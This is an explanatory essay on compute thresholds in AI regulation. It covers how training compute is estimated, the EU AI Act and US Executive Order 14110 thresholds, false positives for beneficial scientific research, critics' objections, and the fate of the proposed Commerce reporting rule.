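# Compute thresholds in AI regulation and the cost of false positives for beneficial research

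## Training compute, thresholds and false positives

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an AI model above which a law imposes a duty on the developer or presumes that the model is risky. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets its threshold at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. In the United States, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on entering office. It set a threshold of 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA and proteins. Several US states have since written thresholds into statute, and in 2026 the level of the threshold came into dispute in Washington and California.

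Regulators like to use training compute as a measure because developers can calculate it before training a model, and because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable. Critics reply that compute is a poor guide to danger and that thresholds based on it also catch models needed for medicine and science. Judging that criticism requires knowing how high the thresholds are, what a developer must do after crossing one, and what would count as a false positive.

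### A total, not a speed

An AI model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly as it processes the training data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in that process. Almost all of these operations today use floating-point numbers, which computers use to approximate real numbers, so training compute is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP.

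Training compute is a total number of operations, while FLOP/s, the figure chip makers advertise, is the number of operations a chip can perform each second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled, which would make FLOP/s the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. Over a week at that rate, it would perform 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

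People who write about these laws sometimes confuse total operations with operations per second. One version of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gave a European threshold of 10²³ as "floating point operations per second", though another copy of the page has the unit right. A computer that fast would need about 320 million A100s. Executive Order 14110 also had a reporting threshold for computing clusters based on their capacity per second, but the thresholds discussed here all apply to models and count total operations.

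### The 6ND estimate

Nobody counts the operations one by one. For language models the standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters, and D the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model processes in training. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) set it out in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter needed to train the model on one token. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 operations. The backward pass, which works back from the error in the prediction to find how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, or 4. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a code-writing model, explains that the backward pass computes gradients, which measure how the error responds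 to a small change, for both the parameters and the inputs to every layer. Each set of gradients takes roughly as much computation as the forward pass. Kaplan and colleagues leave the work of comparing tokens with one another out of the formula because it is a small share of the total unless the model reads very long passages at once.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B makes a good test because the company published all the inputs. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), it has 405 billion parameters and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

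6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta's own figure is the same.

Both inputs to the formula, the parameter count and the number of training tokens (D), can mislead. Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only a fraction of their parameters on each token. Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, counts only these active parameters, according to its methods page, *Estimation*. The choice can move a model across a legal threshold. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, lists an open model called Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active on any one token, and 17 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is therefore about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 400 billion parameters would give 4.1 × 10²⁵, wrongly putting the model at about four times the European threshold. D includes repeated tokens. The European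 Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the example of a model trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, for which D is about 10 trillion.

The other method estimates compute from the hardware, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. According to Epoch AI, that share, called utilisation, is typically 30 to 50% in large training runs. The European Commission accepts either method and allows developers a 30% margin of error. Outsiders estimating the compute behind a secretive company's model have far less information. Epoch AI allows a factor of 3 in either direction on its most confident entries and a factor of about 31 on its most speculative, which include its estimate for GPT-4. A factor of 31 is larger than the gap between the European and American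 thresholds.

Rules can also differ in which compute they count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long initial run on general data, partly because later fine-tuning usually adds only around 1%. The AI Act counts cumulative compute, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. The difference was small for most 2024 models, but it matters for a model just under a threshold.

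### 10²³, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ on one scale

Written as exponents, the three numbers look like near neighbours. They are a hundredfold and then a tenfold apart.

| Training compute | Multiple of the row above | Where a rule has used it | Time on one A100 at full speed | Chip rental at 2024 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | | Executive Order 14110, for biological models; the Commission's working test for a general-purpose AI model | about 10 years | about $70,000 |
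| 10²⁵ FLOP | 100 | AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | about 1,000 years | about $7 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10 | Executive Order 14110, for models in general | about 10,000 years | about $70 million |

The two larger rental figures come from Heim and Koessler, and the smallest is scaled down from them in proportion. The figures cover only the final training run, not salaries or failed experiments, and assume an hourly price that Heim and Koessler call rather optimistic. They still give a fair idea of who can reach each threshold. A university group with a grant can reach 10²³, but hardly any such group could pay for 10²⁶.

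*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) puts the training compute of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP and that of Google's PaLM at 2.5 × 10²⁴. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four times the European threshold but well under 10²⁶. Small models can also take a lot of compute to train. Qwen3-1.7B, an open model in *UberWeb*'s table, has about a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters but comes out slightly above it in compute, at 3.7 × 10²³, because its developers trained it on 120 times as many tokens.

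Epoch AI finds that training compute has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, a rate at which it increases tenfold about every nineteen months. When Heim and Koessler wrote in July 2024, no developer had officially reported a model above 10²⁶ FLOP. Epoch AI projects that there will be tens to hundreds of them by 2030. A threshold set to cover only the most advanced models will therefore cover many ordinary ones within a few years.

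### The trigger and the duty

A rule has a trigger, which determines which models the law covers, and a duty, which is what their developers must then do. The compute threshold is part of the trigger. Heim and Koessler treat the trigger and the duty as separate decisions. A policymaker chooses a metric and a value for it, then chooses which requirements to attach. Legislators can therefore move the threshold or lighten the duty, and neither change requires the other.

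Notification is one of the lighter obligations that a compute threshold can trigger. Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the government about models above its thresholds, report how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and share the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model, but it did not require them to run those tests. The AI Act goes further, requiring developers above its threshold to evaluate their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes heavier proposals. Four US senators, Romney, Reed, Moran and King, proposed requiring developers to get a licence before deployment. The proposed Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 would have required registration and benchmark tests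 at lower levels of compute, and a safety plan and a permit before training could begin at higher levels. Some authors would add a ceiling above which nobody could train a model, with narrow exceptions.

Suppose each of these rules applies to the same harmless model. Under a notification rule, the developer fills in a form and continues. Under a testing rule, it pays for evaluations that find nothing. Under a permit rule, it waits until an official approves, with its chips idle or rented to someone else. Under a ban, it never builds the model. The threshold and the mistake are the same in every case, but the consequences range from a few hours of staff time to the loss of everything the model would have done.

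Heim and Koessler therefore argue that cruder metrics should trigger less burdensome and less final requirements. They regard training compute as a very crude proxy for risk, so they would use it as an initial filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, and base the choice of safety measures mostly on tests of what the model can do. A law can also let developers contest the result of crossing a threshold. Under the AI Act, crossing 10²⁵ operations creates a presumption of systemic risk, which the developer may try to rebut.

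### False positives and false negatives

A false positive is a model above the threshold that does not pose the risk the rule is meant to address, and a false negative is a model below the threshold that does. When a rule uses a single threshold, lowering it reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

Both terms depend on the aim of the rule. A model that could never help anyone build a weapon is a false positive under a law about weapons, even if it causes other problems, such as inventing court cases or copying novels. A harmless model is a false positive whether or not it is useful, but mistakenly regulating one that finds new antibiotics does much more harm than regulating one that nobody wants.

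The European Commission's guidelines avoid several potential false positives by adding conditions to the compute test without raising the threshold. They treat training compute above 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, but they also require that it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. In the guidelines' examples, a model that plays chess and one that predicts the weather are each trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, ten times the threshold, but neither counts as general-purpose because neither meets this second condition. A model that only transcribes speech does meet it, since it produces text, but the guidelines still exclude it because it can do only one narrow task.

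Compute thresholds can also produce false negatives, where a dangerous model falls below the threshold. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* gives the example of MegaSyn, a tool for designing drug molecules that was built to avoid toxic ones. When researchers used it to look for the most toxic molecules instead, it produced tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including some known chemical weapons agents. The article argues that specialised models like this may need so little compute that no practical threshold would cover them.

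### Harmless models and useful hazardous ones

MegaSyn was also a useful tool, and arguments about beneficial research tend to go wrong over models like it. The complaint that a threshold catches models that science needs can mean that it catches harmless models, or that it catches models that are both hazardous and valuable. People often make both complaints together, but they call for different remedies.

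Suppose a weather service trains a forecasting model on decades of atmospheric records, using 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, under a law that requires a catastrophic-risk report for every model above 10²⁶ FLOP. The model predicts only wind, rain and temperature, so it is a false positive caused by the law's trigger. Legislators could add a condition like the Commission's, exempt models of this type, or raise the threshold. The first two changes, if drawn narrowly, would free the service from the requirement without reducing safety.

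Suppose a vaccine company trains a model on viral proteins with 3 × 10²³ FLOP, under a law that sets a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for biological models to reduce the risk of engineered pandemics. The model predicts how a virus is likely to mutate, so that a vaccine can be ready in advance. Tests show that the same predictions would help someone make a virus more dangerous. The model is therefore dual-use, meaning that its abilities serve both beneficial research and serious harm. However many lives the vaccine may save, the model is a true positive because it poses the risk the law is meant to reduce. If legislators raised the threshold to 10²⁴ FLOP to exempt the company, the model would become a false negative.

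The company may still have a strong case about which duty it should face. It can argue that a confidential report and some control over who uses the model would deal with most of the danger, and that a licence that takes a year to get would delay the vaccine for little extra safety. The model's benefits belong in that argument, where they can be weighed against the harm a given duty would prevent. For the weather service there is nothing to weigh, because the duty prevents no harm.

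Real models are seldom this easy to sort. Before anyone has tested a biological model, its developer may not know which of these two companies' models it resembles, and a threshold applies at that stage. Some harmless models will therefore be tested only to show that they are harmless. Heim and Koessler accept this, provided that developers can drop precautions that turn out to be unnecessary. They are much more reluctant to let compute alone determine which safety measures a developer must finally adopt, and allow it mainly where the threshold is high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies. A threshold of 10²³ is far too low to meet that condition, because a university laboratory could reach it.

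## Why regulators chose training compute, and the objections

Lennart Heim co-wrote the two works that make the fullest case for compute thresholds. He wrote one with Leonie Koessler for the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, and the other, *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, with Matteo Pistillo, Suzanne Van Arsdale and Christoph Winter of the Institute for Law & AI. Both works defend thresholds only as a way to pick out the models that regulators should look at more closely. Neither claims that compute measures danger, though many of the objections are aimed at that stronger claim.

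### From compute to risk

The case for using training compute begins with scaling laws. Researchers have found that as a model's training compute rises, along with its parameters and data, its loss (its error on data it did not see in training) falls along a fairly smooth curve. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks such as passing exams or writing code. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it, and more people will come to depend on it, so its failures matter more.

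Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, which is why they call compute a very crude proxy. Capability can jump suddenly as loss falls. Pistillo and colleagues cite arithmetic in GPT-3, where early models scored close to zero and performance jumped at about 2 × 10²² FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, but regulators often care about that kind of score, since a recipe for a weapon either works or does not. The link between capability and risk depends on factors outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

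### What compute offers that better measures do not

The obvious alternative to training compute is to test what a model can do, which is more closely related to risk. Pistillo and colleagues list several problems with such tests. No standard set exists, and small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's score. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability but can hardly prove that it lacks one. Thorough testing is also slow and expensive, which is hard on small companies and academics.

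Nobody can test a model before it exists, either. Developers do know the training compute in advance, so a law can require them to protect the model's parameters from theft during training. Effective compute, which adjusts training compute for improvements in algorithms, lacks this advantage, and Heim and Koessler advise regulators against using it for now.

| Measure | How closely it follows risk | When the developer knows it | What an outsider needs to check it |
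|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loosely | Before training | Records of chip use |
| Capability tests | More closely, but still indirectly | During or after training | Access to the model and expert testers |
| Effective compute | As closely as the performance score behind it | After training | Confidential details of the developer's methods |

The outside check on training compute relies on the companies that rent out chips. They already record chip-hours to bill their customers, so they can confirm a rough total without seeing the training data or the model's design.

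Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares most small developers without any special exemption. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and each of them only once or twice a year. But this protection weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the number of operations per dollar on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run that costs $70 million today will cost about $7 million in seven years, and universities that were once below the threshold may start to cross it.

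### The first filter

These strengths and weaknesses explain why Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as an initial filter, with test results determining which safeguards a developer must adopt or may drop. Other areas of law already use such filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess the risks they create, even though a platform of that size may be harmless. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) states that compute is too poor a proxy to define the conditions under which a risky activity may go ahead.

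A compute threshold is meant to avoid missing dangerous models, so regulators have to set it low enough that it also catches some harmless ones as false positives. Suppose a threshold catches twenty models and one of them is dangerous. If developers first have to send the regulator a short report, nineteen of them waste a little time, and the regulator learns about the dangerous model. A heavier initial requirement, such as a permit, would burden the same nineteen developers much more.

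*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) likewise finds little downside to registration above a compute threshold, but says that limits on how developers may deploy a model need careful cost-benefit analysis.

Even a light reporting duty can lead companies to do more than it requires. Although Executive Order 14110 did not require companies to run safety tests, Heim and Koessler point out that a company with no results to report would look irresponsible, so the order pushed companies strongly towards testing. They approve of that pressure, but it could lead a small laboratory with a harmless model to set up a testing programme when it was only required to file a report.

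The argument for using compute as a filter is also weaker outside general-purpose AI. A filter works only if compute is strongly related to risk and a manageable number of developers can reach the threshold. Heim and Koessler doubt that either condition holds in biology, and they are uncertain whether compute thresholds make sense there at all. There is little research on scaling laws for specialised biological tools, and data quality matters much more to what these tools can do. They also need only about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to cover them would cover many developers.

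### Hooker's objection: a weak and changing link

The best-known critic is Sara Hooker, who led Cohere For AI, the research arm of Cohere, which makes language models for businesses. In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), she argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast, so a fixed threshold will probably end up at the wrong level.

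Hooker's main evidence is the progress of small models. On a public leaderboard of open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to about 77% in two years. Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. Hooker credits better data and training methods, and she expects the trend to produce false negatives as small models become capable enough to need an audit but stay below the threshold.

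These comparisons are weaker objections to compute thresholds than they appear, because they are based on parameter counts, while the legal thresholds are set in training operations, and a small model can take as much compute to train as a much larger one. The leaderboard shows that size is a poor guide to ability, but not how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from longer training, which would count toward a compute threshold.

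Hooker also gives reasons to expect false positives. Models that handle many languages tend to need extra compute for each one, so a single threshold may penalise developers for supporting more languages. A threshold also treats two models with equal compute alike even if only one has had safety training. She notes that several biology models had already passed or come close to the American threshold of 10²³ FLOP without looking clearly riskier than their predecessors, and suggests the government may have set it too low.

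Her criticism of the numbers themselves is harder to answer. She found no justification for 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ in any of the policies that used them. Heim and Koessler suggest that the numbers reflect the most advanced models of 2024, which were trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. On their account, the European threshold covered those models, while the American one was meant for models trained with more compute, whose abilities nobody could yet predict. This explains the numbers, but it does not show that models become dangerous at either one. If a new generation of models proves harmless, a threshold set this way will have caught only false positives, and Heim and Koessler would then raise it. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, a late-2024 reply to the critics, also proposes this, with each generation tested before the threshold rises.

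Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically. Regulators would rank models on an index of several measures, including compute, and audit the top 5 to 10%. They could rank biological models separately from general-purpose ones. This would keep the number of audits predictable, whereas a fixed threshold would cover more and more models as the industry grows. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a briefing for policymakers based on Hooker's essay, also recommends dynamic thresholds.

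Auditing only the top tenth of models would also have problems. Someone would have to score every model to identify the top tenth, so developers who now have no duties would have to submit their models for measurement. Some models would also be audited every year, even if all models were safe. For a biology laboratory, a separate ranking for its field could be worse than a fixed threshold, since the best model in a harmless field would always qualify for an audit.

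### Ball's objection: developers want to use less

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, Dean Ball, an American writer on AI policy, compares compute thresholds with the Dodd-Frank Act, which regulates American banks according to their size. Banks generally want to grow, so they tend to move towards the threshold anyway. AI developers pay for compute and want to need less of it, and a legal duty above a certain amount gives them another reason to reduce their use. Some might deliberately keep a capable model below the threshold, which would add to the false negatives.

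Ball sees problems with both raising a compute threshold over time and leaving it fixed. If regulators keep raising it to follow the frontier, it will cover only the largest companies, which in his view already test their models. It will then produce false negatives by missing smaller developers, which soon reach the same abilities with less compute. If regulators leave the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, it will gradually cover much of the industry and produce false positives, since many of the developers it covers will have models that have done no harm.

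The reply to his point about incentives is that a developer who uses less compute with the same method gets a weaker model. Better methods can reduce the compute needed, but leading developers have so far used those gains to build stronger models, and training compute has kept growing. Heim and Koessler answer the objection about the largest companies by saying that governments may want to check developers' claims about their own tests and make sure that every company at the frontier runs them.

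Later work supports Ball's prediction about a fixed threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median projections of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 81 above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, with more models crossing each year than the year before. These projections count all the models the thresholds will catch and don't estimate how many will be false positives. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP in 2028 will probably be more capable than one trained with the same amount in 2024, so some of the additional models may pose the risks the law is meant to address.

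Ball would drop compute as a trigger for regulating models but accepts that compute-based reporting requirements could remain for frontier models. His position is closer to Heim and Koessler's than his essay's title suggests, though they would also require testing, which he would leave to voluntary standards.

### The same capability for less compute

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls algorithmic progress the most widely discussed structural threat to governing AI through compute. Researchers keep finding ways to reach a given level of performance with fewer operations. Pistillo and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms are worth a doubling of the compute budget every nine months, for language models and for image classifiers alike. Put the other way round, the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves every nine months:

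C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/9)

where C₀ is the compute needed at the start and t is the time in months. An ability that first appears in a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 10²⁵ after thirty months and 10²⁴ after five years. The estimates describe general performance, and a particular dangerous ability might become cheaper faster or more slowly.

To keep catching that ability, a regulator has to lower the threshold tenfold every two and a half years. But by then many more developers, including start-ups and universities, can afford to cross it. Heim and Koessler recognise that efficiency gains are a reason both to lower the threshold, so that it follows the risk, and to raise it, so that the burden does not fall on the developers least able to bear it. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

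They treat the nine-month rate as the fastest the threshold might need to fall, because the danger from a given ability can shrink over time. For example, if software companies use AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems, a model that could have caused havoc in 2024 may be much less dangerous three years later. The threshold could then stay the same, or even rise, while the compute needed for the ability falls. This argument depends on society adapting quickly enough, and a regulator cannot tell that from the amount of compute used to train a model.

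*Small models, big threats* (2026) examines what would happen if governments lowered compute thresholds to cover small, dangerous models. It estimates the compute needed for several harmful campaigns that use small AI systems and compares it with the compute needed for ordinary work, including protein structure prediction for biomedical research, transcription for call centres and spam detection. It concludes that a limit low enough to block the harmful campaigns would significantly disrupt many legitimate academic and business uses.

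The study concerns limits on access to compute, such as export controls, under which a project flagged by mistake loses the chips it needs. A reporting rule at the same threshold would harm a protein laboratory far less. But regulators would still receive an enormous number of reports about harmless models and would have trouble finding the few that mattered.

### Computation after training

A threshold on training compute also leaves out inference, the computation used when people run a model. A model can give better answers by writing out a long chain of reasoning first, or by attempting a question many times and selecting the best result, and neither method adds to its training compute. Pistillo and colleagues report that many improvements made after training, including better ways of prompting, improve a model as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some improve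 it more than a twentyfold increase would.

A model can be harmless when it answers at once and dangerous when someone lets it work on a problem for hours, but its training compute is the same in both cases. A training compute threshold can therefore produce false negatives by missing dangerous models. This objection gives no reason to think that harmless models are more likely to cross the threshold, so if anything it supports lowering the threshold rather than raising it.

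In 2024, Heim and Koessler thought improvements after training were unlikely to let a model skip several generations, partly because some techniques work better on larger models. They also suggested that regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to leave a margin for future techniques. However, the lower threshold would cover every model in that tenfold range, including any that no one ever finds a dangerous way to use.

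After OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, Transformer replied to the critics. It conceded that training compute might be becoming less decisive and suggested that laws could also count the compute used for reinforcement learning or inference. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, is part of training, so a law that counts cumulative training compute can include it. Heim and Koessler's advice to count only pre-training compute would need revising for a model whose developer used a lot of compute on reinforcement learning.

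Inference compute is harder to count because the total varies with how each user runs the model, and developers rarely publish the figures.

By September 2026 the objection had become stronger. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes three ways a model can gain ability after training. Users can spend more computation on each answer. Developers can connect the model to tools and memory so that it carries out long tasks as an agent. They can also compress capable models to run on consumer hardware. Ansari concludes that the claim that training compute determines capability is now "empirically false at the frontier", and finds that neither the AI Act nor Executive Order 14110 attached any duty to inference.

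Ansari suggests that an ability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might need only 10²⁴ in a model that makes up the difference with compute at inference. Ansari gives no measurements to support this hundredfold difference, so it is best read as an illustration. The broader conclusion contradicts Heim and Koessler less than it seems to, because they claimed only a correlation. Ansari still considers training compute useful for picking out models for closer examination, but objects to treating it as a complete system of regulation.

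The paper assesses twenty mechanisms that could apply after training, such as recording the compute used for each request, filtering a model's answers and controlling which tools an agent may use. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider already sells the underlying technology. Most of the ratings are Ansari's own judgement, although a second person rated seven of the mechanisms and agreed exactly on five. None of the twenty would be adequate against a highly capable state running the model for its own purposes.

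Rules on use would also shift the burden to users. Recording individual requests intrudes on their privacy, unlike recording one training run, and a hospital or drug company might have to let a provider keep a log of confidential research. These rules also depend heavily on the company that runs the model. Once a developer has published a model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can run it without going through a provider, and the best opportunity to examine it has passed. A regulator who wants to examine models before release needs some way to choose which ones, and the developer already knows the training compute by then.

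## Executive Order 14110 and its lower threshold for biological models

According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Executive Order 14110 was the first real-world example of a compute threshold. Its threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower than the one for other models, but developers above it only had to provide information. This makes the order a useful test of the complaint that thresholds hold back beneficial research.

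### What developers had to report

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center at George Mason University describes as a Cold War-era law granting the president powers to ensure the nation's defence. Biden therefore did not need Congress to pass a new law.

Under section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring companies that were developing certain powerful models, or showed an intent to, to report:

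- their current and planned training, including the physical and digital security around it
- who owned and held the model's parameters, and how the company protected them
- the results of red-team tests, and what the company had done to make the model safer

The National Institute of Standards and Technology had 270 days to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, a company had to report the results of any tests it had already run for a list of dangers, such as the model making biological weapons easier to build or copying itself.

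The duty covered potential "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters and uses in a wide range of contexts. They also had to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health, or be easy to modify to do so. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against misuse.

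Because nobody can test for such abilities before training, Biden directed Commerce to set technical conditions for which models the duty covered, and to update them regularly. Until it did, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or with more than 10²³ if trained "using primarily biological sequence data".

These temporary thresholds were broader than the definition because they covered "any model" above them. A protein model could easily fall outside the definition, since it learns from one kind of data, is useful mainly in one field and may have only a few billion parameters. But a laboratory that relied on the definition to avoid reporting a model above the thresholds would have been taking a legal risk.

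### Why biology got a lower threshold

Section 4.2 gives no reason for choosing 10²³, and neither do the order's biosecurity provisions in section 4.4. Commerce repeated the number a year later without explaining it. Hooker's suggestion that the government set the threshold too low is hard to assess because there is no official reasoning to check.

Outsiders have suggested reasons for a lower threshold, though not for this particular number. *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, takes the order's biosecurity provisions as a sign that the White House saw biological risk as a major concern, and notes that the lower threshold gives biological models more oversight. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* adds that specialised models use much less compute than general-purpose ones.

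A single threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed all the leading protein and DNA models of the time. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, models such as Meta's ESM2-15B took 10²² FLOP or more to train, and the largest, a Chinese protein model called xTrimoPGLM-100B, took about 6 × 10²³.

Officials may have set each threshold by picking a round number a little above most of the leading models in its field, much as Heim and Koessler suggest for the general threshold. The biological threshold of 10²³ was roughly ten times the compute of ESM2-15B, and the general threshold of 10²⁶ was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4. This is a guess, but it explains the numbers better than any known fact about biological risk.

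The biological threshold, however, was closer to existing models. No known model had reached the general threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, but xTrimoPGLM-100B had passed the biological threshold of 10²³ before Biden signed the order. Epoch AI counted over a dozen other models within a factor of ten of the biological threshold, and found that the compute used to train biological models had been growing eight- to tenfold a year. At that rate, successors to a model trained with 10²² FLOP would reach the threshold in about a year, even without new evidence about their dangers.

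Biden also set the threshold before seeing the research that might have justified it. The same order gave the Department of Homeland Security 180 days to assess which types of AI model might help people make biological and other weapons. It gave the Defense Department 120 days to hire the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to study how AI models trained on biological data could increase biosecurity risks and how AI could reduce them. A government can reasonably set a provisional threshold while it waits for such studies, but it needs to revise the number once the results arrive.

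Some biosecurity specialists who wanted regulation suggested a much higher threshold. *AI and Biosecurity* (2024) argues that voluntary risk assessment will not be enough, partly because academics face pressure to publish quickly and model developers lack expertise in biosecurity. But it proposes regulating only a narrow set of advanced biological models at first, and gives 10²⁶ as an example of a compute threshold. No biological model was near that level. The developers of ESM3, a protein model announced in 2024, believed they had used more compute than any previous biological model, and Biohub's *ESM3* puts the total at just over 10²⁴ FLOP.

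### What "primarily biological" left out

The lower threshold applied only to models trained mainly on biological sequences, so a developer could avoid it by mixing in enough text. Epoch AI works through an example. Public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences. With an average length of 200 amino acids, and one token for each amino acid, the total is

7 × 10⁹ × 200 = 1.4 × 10¹² tokens

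A general-purpose model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP typically learns from about ten trillion tokens. Even if its developer included every known protein sequence, only about 14% of the training data would be biological. The developer would not have to report the model, because its training compute would be well below 10²⁶ FLOP.

Galactica-120B, a language model from 2022, is a real example of this gap. Its developers used more than 10²³ FLOP and included protein and gene databases in the training data, but most of the data was text, so Epoch AI thinks the lower threshold probably did not cover it. Mixed models like this may match or exceed the abilities of smaller, purely biological models that developers did have to report, in which case the threshold would produce false negatives. The biological threshold also would not have covered MegaSyn, because the small drug molecules it designs are not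 biological sequences.

The threshold was also too broad, because it treated all biological sequences alike even though most have no obvious connection to weapons. In UniProtKB, one of the main protein databases, 97% of the entries come from cellular organisms such as plants, animals and bacteria, and 2% from viruses. A model trained on plant enzymes would have crossed the threshold at the same amount of training compute as one trained on influenza sequences. Later proposals for screening biological models try to distinguish such models by their training data.

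Another biological safeguard in the order did not depend on compute. The Federal Register text directs agencies that fund life-science research to require grant holders to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from suppliers that follow a federal screening framework. This requirement applies when someone tries to turn a design into physical material, whichever model produced the design. A laboratory with a harmless protein model might have to do little more than change suppliers.

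### The Commerce Department's proposed rule

Commerce started collecting information before it had a formal rule. On 26 January 2024, its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, models of this kind. Three days later, the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to make developers of the most powerful AI systems report to the government (Norman-Diamond, 2024).

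BIS then proposed a permanent system, which the Federal Register (2024) published on 11 September. Every quarter, developers would have to email BIS about any training run above 10²⁶ operations that they were conducting or planned to conduct within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have to report. BIS would reply with questions about training plans, security, red-team results and who owns the model's parameters.

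Developers would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an answer that BIS found incomplete, and seven days to reply to any further questions, although they could ask for more time on these. A developer whose activities had ended would still have to confirm this to BIS every quarter for seven quarters.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for most models | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
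| Threshold for biological models | 10²³ operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Who had to report | Companies | Any US person or organisation, including universities |
| How often | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |
| Estimated burden | None given | 5,000 hours a year for all respondents together |

In the proposed rule, BIS acknowledged the order's threshold of 10²³ operations for biological models but planned to cover those models in a separate survey. BIS did not give a date for the survey or say what questions it would include.

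BIS estimated that between zero and fifteen companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. If fifteen companies shared the 5,000 hours of reporting equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or roughly eight weeks of one person's full-time work. That would be a very small burden for a company that can pay for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

BIS also certified that the rule would not have a significant effect on small organisations, because only those with vast computing power could cross the thresholds. This reasoning holds at 10²⁶ FLOP but not at 10²³, which a university group can afford. The proposed rule contains no estimate of the burden on laboratories above the biological threshold, which were the least able to bear it.

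BIS accepted comments until 11 October 2024. It asked in particular whether quarterly reporting was too frequent, how it should store such sensitive information and whether the technical thresholds were right.

The Defense Production Act lets the government collect information to study whether American industry can support the national defence. BIS therefore also wanted to know which AI models defence manufacturers could use in their products, and whether the government should encourage companies to develop particular types of model. Information about safe and useful models is relevant to those questions, so such models are false positives only in relation to the rule's other aim of finding models with dangerous abilities.

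### Revocation, and what companies reported

President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. The Commerce rule was still a proposal. Executive Order 14179 required agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new administration's policy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes the proposed rule's fate as uncertain.

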